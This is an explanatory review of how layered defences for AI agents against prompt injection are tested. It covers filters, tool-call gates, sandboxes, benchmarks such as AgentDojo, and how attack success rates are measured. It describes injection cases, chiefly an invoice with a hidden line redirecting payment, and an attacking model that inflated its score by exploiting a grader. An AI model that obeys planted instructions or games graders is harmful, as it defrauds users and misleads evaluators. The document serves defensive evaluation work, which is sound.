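# Adversarial evaluation of layered safety defences for AI agents

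## AI agents, their layers of defence and how they are tested

Adversarial evaluation of an AI agent means attacking it under controlled conditions to measure how well its defences hold. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, which let it send email, edit files, move money or run commands on a computer. Developers seldom rely on the model alone to stay on the user's task, so they add filters, checks on its actions and limits on what its programs can reach. Each mechanism that can be removed separately is a layer, and an agent's layers together form its defence stack. An evaluator wants to know how often an attacker gets through the whole stack, and which layers account for the failures of the rest.

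### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with software that acts on that text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines this loop formally. The user's request is the first observation, o₀. At step i, the agent A takes the latest observation and produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). The action is usually a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as "send money" with a recipient and an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the call in the environment E and returns the result, oᵢ = E(cᵢ), which the model reads before it chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when it reaches the step limit.

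Nearly everything an agent does to the outside world passes through a tool call, which has a fixed format that a program can check. The text that comes back, such as an email or a web page, has no fixed format and enters the same stream of words as the user's request. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that a chatbot that goes wrong at this point usually produces only a bad answer, whereas an agent can alter files or call a privileged service, and then read the altered state back as input to its next decision.

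### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of someone emailing your assistant and telling it to forward all your emails to a third party. OpenAI's list of channels for such instructions includes attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and forum posts.

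Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the distinction: a jailbreak tries to defeat the model's own safety training, while prompt injection depends on an application mixing trusted and untrusted text. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in the kind of injection that threatens agents. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, therefore uses one benchmark of openly malicious user requests, AgentHarm, and another, AgentDojo, in which the user is honest and the attack is in the data.

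Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never have such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no internal division between instruction and data. Willison (2026) reports research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models could not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted text, even with tags around each.

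### A payments assistant

Suppose a company runs a payments assistant. An employee asks it to pay an invoice from a regular supplier. An attacker has added a line of text to the invoice, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the assistant to change the payee to an account they control.

The company has four layers of defence. A filter scans the invoice before the model reads it. The model is trained to disregard instructions in documents. A gate compares the recipient of every proposed payment with a list of known suppliers. A network sandbox lets the assistant's software connect only to the company's bank and mail server.

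This attack is fairly hard to defend against. The employee does want a payment, so the attacker only has to change a value in an expected tool call.

### The layers in the order an attack meets them

The first layer is the input filter. A filter is a classifier that reads text going into or out of the model and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. At the input, it reads the invoice and often little else. Designs differ in what happens after the filter flags something. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude coding agent, the suspect content still reaches the model, but with a warning added to the model's context. Google's Chrome browser runs a classifier alongside the agent and holds back actions based on flagged content, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025).

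A filter can stop the hidden line before it does any harm, but only if it recognises the line as an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares this to detecting a lie without the necessary context, and reports that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks. A malicious note about new bank details, for example, can look like ordinary business correspondence. Filters also raise false alarms. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter named PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

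The next layer is the model, whose resistance depends on its training and on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It has more information than any other layer because its context includes the employee's request, the invoice and the available tools, so it can detect that the employee never asked for a new payee. Chrome's developers train their model on known attacks and mark outside content so that the model gives it less weight. OpenAI says safety training defeats most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT. Even so, one email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. The model is itself the target of these attacks, and its tendency to refuse can vary with the wording.

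An output filter checks what the model writes. It can catch confidential data before it is sent, though it may lack information about why the data is there. ChatGPT has a similar check, Safe Url, which detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, then blocks it or asks the user. Output filters matter most where no tool call occurs. If the hidden line persuades the assistant to tell the employee that the supplier has changed banks, the employee may make the bank transfer by hand, which would not trigger any check on tool calls.

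The gate is a check outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed tool call. It receives the tool's name and arguments, and needs no information about the invoice. If the recipient's account is not on the supplier list, the gate stops the payment, however persuasive the hidden text was. It will still pass an inflated amount, or a payment to the wrong supplier on the list, unless somebody has written rules for those too. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that harm can arise from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had authority to take, so checking calls one at a time can miss it.

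How finely a gate checks makes a large difference. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a crude gate in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside content, and loses access to the others. Attacks then succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But in 17% of the paper's cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. The payments assistant falls in that group, so only a check on the recipient helps there.

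The next layer is human approval, if the designer has included it. Chrome's agent tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. An employee who compares the account number with an earlier invoice would catch the fraud, but people tire of reviewing requests. In an Anthropic test summarised by hyrax.dev, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937. The human rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were reviewing computer commands, and a clerk who approves three payments a day may well do better.

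The last layer is the sandbox, an operating-system or network boundary that limits what an executed action can reach. It restricts connections and file paths without interpreting what an action means. The company's sandbox would stop the assistant from uploading customer records to a stranger's server, but it can't detect the altered payee, because a fraudulent transfer goes to the same bank over the same connection as a legitimate one. The company therefore has only the other three layers against this attack.

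### Judging meaning and enforcing rules

Filters and the model's training work by interpreting text, so a change of wording can change the result. The supplier list and the network boundary don't interpret text, and nothing the model writes changes the list. David C advises designers to rely more on this second type of safeguard, and to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model has.

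A gate can stand outside the model and still not belong to the second type. Chrome's User Alignment Critic approves or vetoes each action, but it is itself a language model, so its decisions are still judgements. Its designers protect it by showing it only metadata about the action and no raw web content, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes enforcement much further. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the mechanism. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, with no access to tools, extracts values from the untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before any tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

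For the invoice, the program might read the file, extract the account and amount, and pay. The hidden line cannot add a step, but it can still corrupt the extracted account number. A policy can use the tags to refuse any recipient whose source is the invoice. That would also block the genuine payment, unless the account number comes from somewhere the company trusts, such as its supplier list. CaMeL has other limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) observes that planning in advance fails when the untrusted data specifies the steps of the task, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) acknowledges that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

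Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, inserts a policy P between the model and its tools without changing the agent, so the environment executes P(cᵢ) instead of the call cᵢ. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the experimenters automatically approved every change that allowed new calls.

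The guarantee depends on how good the rules and the approvals are. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that policies must be correct and complete, and warns that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen them. Progent also does not block attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires. Despite these limits, *Evolution Under Fire* (November 2026) still uses CaMeL and Progent as comparison defences.

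### What evaluators measure

An attack suite is the set of attack cases that an evaluator runs against a defence, or the procedure that generates them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those cases in which the attacker succeeds, under a stated definition of success. Benign success is the share of ordinary tasks that the defended agent still completes.

An ASR means little without the agent's score on benign tasks, since an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *CT0* (2026) reports a small experiment with 32 tasks and 64 attacked runs. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and the attacker succeeded in 16 runs. One guard model cut the attacker's successes to 4, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another guard model, the attacker succeeded twice and the agent completed 22 tasks, so the first guard lost more tasks than security required.

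Ablation means removing or disabling one layer and repeating the test. The resulting change in ASR is that layer's marginal contribution, given the other layers present. For example, removing the sandbox from the payments assistant would not change the rate of payee fraud.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the public test bed that appears most often in this literature. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has its own tools and dummy data, with marked places where an attacker's text can go, such as the body of an email. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal in the same environment is to get as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. Together, they are nearly the same as the invoice case.

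The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 629 security cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases for version 1.2.1, with the whole increase in the workspace environment.

| Environment | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Security cases (2024) | Security cases (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
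| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

After each run, short programs determine the outcome by inspecting the environment, for example to see whether the money moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark also runs each attacker goal as if it were an honest request, which shows whether the agent is capable of carrying it out.

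Researchers were still using AgentDojo throughout 2026, but not always the same parts of it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in all four environments, while *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses 130 pairs of task and goal. Two studies that report results on AgentDojo may therefore use different test cases. They may also use different attacks, because its designers meant it to be a framework to which others would add their own.

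### What the attacker knows

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", and security engineers use the rule to decide how much knowledge to grant an attacker. For a defence stack, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the attacker knows which filter is in use, how the developer has instructed the model and what the gate checks. Passwords and other credentials are still assumed to be secret, because the company can replace them after a leak more easily than it can replace its whole design.

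Test results can be badly distorted if the simulated attacker knows too little about the target. Debenedetti and colleagues varied how the injected text addressed its target and found an ASR of 45.8% with neutral wording, 47.7% with the correct names of the user and the model, and 23.7% with the wrong model name. A test that used the wrong name would have made the agent look about twice as safe as it was, and a real attacker could have removed that apparent advantage by learning the model's name. The attacker's knowledge matters even more for adaptive attacks, which are designed for or revised against a particular defence, than for fixed attacks written in advance. For example, an attacker who knows that the payments assistant checks recipients against a supplier list will try to get an account onto the list rather than request payment to an unknown one.

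## What counts as a successful attack

An attack on an agent goes through several steps before it does damage, and it can fail at any of them. An evaluator who counts the runs in which a hidden instruction changed the model's behaviour will therefore get a higher attack success rate (ASR) than one who counts the runs in which money went missing, even if both look at the same runs.

### The stages of one attack

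In the altered invoice example, the input filter must first let the hidden line through so that the model reads it. The model then has to propose the harmful call, a payment to the attacker, with complete arguments, including a usable account number and an amount. The gate has to permit the call, and the call has to run, which means that the payment request reaches the bank. Finally, the call has to take effect, with the money arriving in the attacker's account.

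An evaluator can define ASR at any of these stages, as the number of runs that reached the stage divided by the total number of runs. Suppose the company tests its assistant ten times on each of 20 differently worded invoices. In five of the invoices, the hidden line names an account that the attacker got onto the supplier list through an earlier fraud. In the other 15, the account is unknown to the company. The counts in this table are invented.

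| Stage | Runs that reach it (invented) | Share of all 200 runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the hidden line | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| It proposes the harmful payment | 60 | 30% | 37.5% |
| It supplies complete arguments | 48 | 24% | 80% |
| The gate permits the call | 12 | 6% | 25% |
| The payment request reaches the bank | 10 | 5% | 83% |
| The money arrives | 8 | 4% | 80% |

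The ASR is 30% if success means a harmful proposal and 4% if it means stolen money. The 4% becomes 5% (8 of 160) if we exclude the 40 runs in which the model never saw the attack because the filter had removed the line. All three figures are correct, but the 4% is closest to what the company stands to lose, and the 30% shows how often the company depends on the layers after the model.

### Where studies stop counting

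Published studies measure success at different stages. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scores only the model turn that follows the injection. The right tool name earns 0.4 points, the arguments share the other 0.6, and a total above 0.99 counts as success. This is ASR at the complete-arguments stage, which is 24% in the invoice table. It is a reasonable way to test a model, but the scoring ends before any gate or sandbox can act.

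*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), by contrast, counts an attack as successful in one of its two tasks only if the agent opens a connection to the attacker's machine and the secrets the attacker is after are read. In the other task, the agent has to push altered code to the company's internal repository. A reviewer read the transcripts of all 1,200 runs to decide which attacks had succeeded, and also recorded whether the agent's final answer warned the user.

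Some studies report rates for several stages of an attack. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents that operate Android phones, reports separate rates for any sign of influence, at least one unauthorised action, and full success. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) separates harmful calls that the agent proposed from attacks that verifiably changed something, such as a ledger or a mailbox. With no defence, the agent proposed the harmful call in 49.2% of runs but the attack took effect in only 33.3%, so about a third of the proposals had no effect even though no layer blocked them.

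Choosing which attacks to include in the total requires as much care as deciding which ones succeeded. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a gate and a sandbox with 122 disguised commands. Five had names so garbled that the Windows command shell could never have run them. Jing excluded those five so that the gate would not get credit for stopping attacks that could not have worked.

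Jing also sent 94 of the commands to the real sandbox. Sixteen ran, and five of those had an effect. If every command that ran counts as a success, the success rate is 17%. If only the five with an effect count, the rate is 5.3% of all 94 commands, or 7.6% of the 66 that Jing considered a fair test of the sandbox. Even "effect" was too broad a criterion. Three of the five commands deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox allows changes, and stray files that the agent had made for itself left the result of a fourth unclear. Only one command, or 1.5% of the 66, crossed the sandbox boundary.

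An agent with a long-term memory adds another stage, because it can store an instruction in one session and act on it in a later one. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, scores storing and acting separately. Use of the memory-saving tool does not by itself show that an injection succeeded, because in one set of runs Claude Haiku 4.5 used the tool to save a security alert about the attack. For the commercial models, Leong therefore checked whether the stored text named the attacker's address.

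### Success within k attempts

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker who fails may simply try again. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier paper that compared two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate got 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the other got a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates therefore measure different things, and their difference does not establish which method is better.

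Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak method. They sent each request 50 times with the randomness turned up, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge and about the same number of tries. Most of the others had scored below 60%.

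The formula cannot safely convert a one-attempt rate into a k-attempt rate, because p varies from case to case. In the invoice test, applying it to the 4% per-run rate predicts at least one success in ten runs on about 34% of the invoices. But only the five invoices whose accounts were on the supplier list could have produced the eight thefts. If the thefts fell on four of those, the ten-attempt rate is 4 of 20, or 20%.

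*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Across five attacker goals, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so some goals must have been much harder than others.

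The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for a later model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan: 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula would have predicted about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. A buyer could see the same product quoted at 4.7% or 63%, depending on the number of attempts. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded against an agent operating a graphical interface 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

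The possible denominators for a success rate differ especially widely in competitions. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models in the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. Attackers succeeded against every model at least once, so the success rate per model was 100%, but that figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary attempt worked.

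*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with over 500 participants. In one challenge, only 0.4% of submissions got past a defence called MELON, but at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers also attacked automatically. The researchers warn that beginners and people resubmitting the same text can lower the success rate per submission.

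An attempt may also mean a repeat of the same text or a revised version of it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports both how often the first, unrevised attempt succeeded and how often at least one attempt succeeded, for the same 1,024 cases. The section on adaptive attacks covers how revision affects a defence. For plain repeats, the right number of attempts, k, depends on the attacker's situation. A test should use k = 100 if the attacker can send a hundred invoices unnoticed, but a much smaller k can be justified if the system locks out a sender after one failure.

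### What a small test can establish

If the company tries 30 independent attacks and none succeeds, the measured ASR is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is fairly large.

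For 30 attacks without a success, the bound is 10%. An attack that works one time in ten would still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the company needs about 300 independent attacks without a success. Other methods give slightly different limits. For 0 successes in 20, Yin puts the upper end of the interval at 16%, while the shortcut gives 15%.

The bound depends on whether the runs are independent. Yin tested each stack on 30 harmful scenarios, with 12 variants of the attack on each, and two stacks each had no successful attacks in 360 runs. If all the runs were independent, the bound would be about 0.8%. If the 12 variants of a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound goes back to 10%. The right bound is probably between these two figures.

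Results can also cluster by wording. Yin ran an undefended agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using four styles of attack equally often, and 19 of the 25 successes came from one style and none from another. Extra runs that only reword a style the model always recognises add little evidence.

Comparing two defences requires even more data. Leong calculates that a test with 40 runs per defence has only a 21% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0% and 10%. Finding no significant difference in a test this small is therefore weak evidence that a layer does nothing.

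### The same case, run again

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. Models can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0, where they should always pick the most likely token. Jing asked three models to judge each of 150 proposed actions five times at this setting. Depending on the model, the five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

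These percentages mean that a language model used as a gate may allow a payment on one run and refuse it on the next. They do not translate directly into an error margin for ASR, because Jing's models were judging actions and not carrying out tasks. Other set-ups vary less. When Yin repeated the main tests three times, ASR did not change, and the rate at which the model proposed the harmful call had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

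Results that are consistent within one session can also change in a later one. Leong ran most conditions 40 times at temperature 0, and the attack nearly always succeeded in either none of the runs or all of them. In April, removing the memory-recall tool from Qwen-3-32B stopped the attack in all 40 runs. In June, with the model's reasoning mode off, the same defence failed in all 40 runs, but in a later rerun the attack succeeded in 0 of 7.

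The 3/n bound for the April result is 7.5%, far from the June result. Forty repeats on one server in one session share the same software and hardware conditions, so no interval computed from them can account for variation in those conditions. It is better to spread the repeats over different days and restarts.

### Graders make mistakes

Many evaluators use an automatic judge to decide whether each attack succeeded, because reading every transcript is slow. The judge is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with grading instructions.

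*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares such judges with human majority votes on 596 model responses. It reports precision, the share of attacks the judge labelled successful that really were, and recall, the share of successful attacks the judge found. The trained classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed few successful attacks but raised some false alarms. Three general models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The model with the lowest recall missed 94% of the successful attacks, so an evaluator relying on it would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

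Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect as an equation. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the same thing as recall, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly calls successful. They give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistake, and the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

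False alarms matter most for well-defended systems, because nearly all attacks on them fail and a judge can mistake any failure for a success. For example, if a judge catches 90% of successes and has a false positive rate of 5% (invented figures), a system with a true attack success rate of 1% would appear to have one of nearly 6%.

Judge errors can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case where the attack with the highest reported ASR became the weakest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Taking the maximum over many attempts makes judge errors matter more, because one false positive in a hundred responses is enough to record a success.

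The errors above are accidental, but an attack can also exploit the grader. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by rewarding it for high scores. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score therefore didn't measure how well the defence worked. They argue more generally that safety classifiers are machine-learning models with the same weaknesses as the systems they grade, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

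AgentDojo uses short programs to judge whether an attack succeeded. An injection cannot persuade these programs, but they can detect only the outcomes their programmer anticipated. In an audit of the banking runs, Yin found that the official checks missed 11 of 75 attacks carried out through tool calls, or 14.7%. All 11 involved transfers or redirected payments to the attacker's account, and an independent reviewer confirmed them. A stricter blind review was still pending. Nasr and colleagues also found failures in AgentDojo's automatic evaluation during their contest, and used human judges to settle appeals.

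Graders disagree more about partial successes than complete ones. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two graders scored the same 14,560 runs and found full success in 5.6% and 5.3% of them. When partial compliance counted too, the figures were 7.6% and 12.6%. An evaluator who wants to report influence as well as damage therefore has to define "partial" carefully.

An agent may also show the suspicious behaviour when nobody is attacking it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) corrects for this by running the same model on clean documents and subtracting the rate at which the behaviour appears there. The payments company could likewise run its assistant on ordinary invoices to measure how often it pays the wrong supplier without an attack.

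### Benign success on the same configuration

A buyer looking only at ASR could not distinguish between two stacks in Yin's experiment, because both have an ASR of zero. One combines a gate that requires a recorded confirmation for risky actions with strict checks on the arguments, and it completed 20 of 20 ordinary tasks. The other combines a warning in the system prompt with a keyword filter, and it completed none.

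Less extreme cases are easier to miss. When Nasr and colleagues put Protect AI's injection filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ASR of a fixed attack fell from 30% to 15%, and benign success fell from 74% to 39%. Both rates roughly halved, so part of the apparent security may just come from the agent getting less done. The comparison is slightly uneven because they measured benign success on all of AgentDojo's tasks and ASR on a selection.

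ASR and benign success should be measured with the same model, filter thresholds, tool permissions and rules for human approval. Otherwise a developer could report the ASR of a strict filter alongside the benign success of a lenient one, a combination no user would get. Approval rules are easy to overlook. In Jing's main figures, every request for confirmation counts as granted, which is sensible for an agent that can approve its own actions but would overstate the ASR of a system with an attentive human reviewer.

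Benign tasks must also make the agent use the tools that the attack needs. In Leong's main test, an attacker's stored instruction told the agent to copy outgoing emails to an outside address, and the user later asked for a draft. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they also sent hardly any email. When Leong supplied the text and asked the models to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

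A benign score based on drafting would not have exposed the problem. Leong's measure counts a task as complete if the agent tries to draft or send the email, whoever the recipient is. The same run can therefore count as both a benign success and a successful attack. For the payments assistant, a sound benign test would require that the right supplier receive the right amount.

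## Designing the attack suite

A success rate describes only the cases tested, so the choice of cases can change the result as much as the definition of success can. The eight steps in designing a suite are naming the outcome to prevent, listing the channels through which an attacker's content can enter, specifying what the attacker knows and can observe, choosing families of attack, writing the cases, adding harmless cases that resemble them, adding deliberate faults, and freezing everything before the first test.

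### The outcome and the ways in

For the payments assistant, the outcome to prevent is money reaching an account that does not belong to the supplier. Defining it as "the assistant obeys a hidden instruction" would be worse, because that would exclude a forged invoice that prints the wrong account number but contains no instruction.

A suite may need to test for several harmful outcomes. Chu sorts attackers' goals into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Changing a payee breaches integrity, and sending customer records outside the company breaches confidentiality. An attacker could also breach availability by adding text to a rival's invoices that makes the filter reject them all. If the suite measured only theft, the filter would get a perfect score despite this attack.

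Next, the evaluator lists everything the assistant reads and who can write to it. The invoice and its covering email are obvious, but the assistant may also read the supplier's website, the supplier list (which matters if suppliers can edit their own details), its own memory, and the descriptions that come with its tools. Chu names six kinds of party whose honesty an agent may depend on: its developer, the company operating it, its users, other agents, the suppliers of its software and models, and the outside environment, such as documents and web pages. Planting text in invoices tests only the outside environment.

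### What the attacker knows and can observe

Attackers can have three levels of access to a model or filter:

- **Full internals.** The attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the text would affect the output. This is often called white-box access.
- **Output scores.** The attacker cannot see inside, but each reply comes with numbers, such as the probability of each token or a filter's risk score. These show whether a failed attempt came close.
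- **Outputs only.** The attacker sees replies and actions, and has to work out the rest by trial and error.

An attacker's level of access can differ between layers of the same stack. If the company's filter is a public model, an attacker can download it and inspect all of that layer's internals. If the filter is a web service that returns a risk score, anyone with an account can see the scores. A fraudster who posts an invoice and waits for the money has even less access than an attacker who sees only outputs.

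A threat model is clearer when it states separately what the attacker knows about the design and which outputs the attacker can see. Chu's middle level, gray-box, means that the attacker knows the architecture but doesn't have the weights. It doesn't specify whether the attacker sees any scores.

Two recent studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an attack tool that works from outputs only and has no information about which defences are in place. It does receive the user's request, the agent's tool calls and visible replies, and a signal of whether each attempt worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks as training material, also uses no gradients, but it assumes the attacker knows the defence mechanism. Its search attacks used standard instructions that did not mention the defence, so the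 test used less knowledge than the assumptions allowed.

The payments company might give its test attacker full knowledge of the design, 100 invoices and a view of every tool call. A real fraudster would have much less. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately give their attacker similar advantages because this exposes weaknesses that remain after simple attacks stop working. They add that the resulting rates do not estimate the risk from real attackers.

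### Families and cases

An attack family is a group of cases that exploit the same weakness. Damianakis and Psounis use the PIAtlas catalogue, which sorts injections by how attackers write them. Its six classes target how the model reads the text, the text's apparent source, whether it looks like an instruction, the reasons given for complying, the situation described and the form of reply requested. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

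For the invoice, one attack family could make the hidden line look like part of the employee's request, and another could give a believable business reason for the new account. The gate never reads the text, so it needs its own attack families, which could include payments to the wrong supplier on the list, inflated amounts, and one large payment split into several small ones.

Each case then needs a starting state, the attacker's content and its location, a goal, and a check for success. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios, one of which closely resembles the invoice case. In that scenario, a restocking assistant reads an invoice that the attacker controls, and the attack succeeds if the assistant writes any purchase order with a quantity above 10,000.

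Simple checks like this can still go wrong. In another scenario, the secret is an employee's email address, and the check ignores secrets that appear within a refusal. It recognises refusals by certain words, but one of them is part of the address's domain, so the check can mistake a real leak for a refusal. When Jain and colleagues rescored their 945 main runs with a broader check, successes rose from 108 to 152, although some of the additions only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. They also tested the checks for all 21 scenarios on examples that should pass and others that should fail, which is a sensible precaution for any suite.

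The evaluator should also run every attack with the defences off. An attack that fails there can't show whether the defences work.

### Harmless lookalikes, faults and the freeze

Every attack should have a harmless lookalike. For the payments assistant, these could be a genuine notice of new bank details, the first invoice from a new supplier, or an invoice that orders the reader to pay within 30 days. He et al. suggest that training against injections may teach a model to abandon a task whenever ordinary data contains text phrased as a command. After one kind of training, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%. Testing with lookalikes can show whether this habit explains the drop, but testing with general tasks may not. Chu notes that most published evaluations omit how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour.

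A fault case deliberately breaks part of the defence to test whether the system fails closed, meaning that it refuses any action it cannot check. The company could delete the supplier list, make the filter time out or fill the disk that stores the log. In each case, no payment should go out. An attacker could also cause some of these faults, since a very long invoice might make the filter time out.

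The evaluator freezes the cases, the success checks and the rules for counting before testing the defended system. If a program generates the attacks during the test, the evaluator freezes the program instead, including its model, its instructions and the number of attempts. Developers still need cases to practise on, so Jain and colleagues wrote ten development scenarios separate from the 21 used for evaluation. Freezing stops an evaluator from dropping awkward cases after seeing the results, but keeping the builders from knowing the cases while they work requires a closed test set.

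### A worked case: Jing's 313 cases

Jing built an attack suite for a gate and sandbox that control what an agent can do on a Windows computer. The last column of the table gives an equivalent for the payments assistant.

| Group | Cases | What the group contains | Equivalent for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | 54 | File work in the agent's own workspace, read-only queries, routine commands | Pay a genuine invoice |
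| Dangerous operations | 74 | Deleting protected files, changing privileges, running downloaded programs | Pay an unknown account |
| Evasion | 122 | Forbidden operations expressed in a form that the rules may not recognise | Write the account number in an unusual format |
| Changes after approval | 31 | Altering an approved action, or forging or reusing an approval | Change the payee after a clerk has approved |
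| Faults | 32 | A missing policy, a log that cannot be written, malformed requests | Delete the supplier list |

Jing assumes that the agent is hostile, either on its own or because an injection has taken it over. The agent can issue any command, alter a file after approval and reuse old approvals, but it cannot change the gate, the policy or the log. The suite therefore starts after the model has proposed an action. It tests the gate and the sandbox, but not input filters or the model's resistance to injection.

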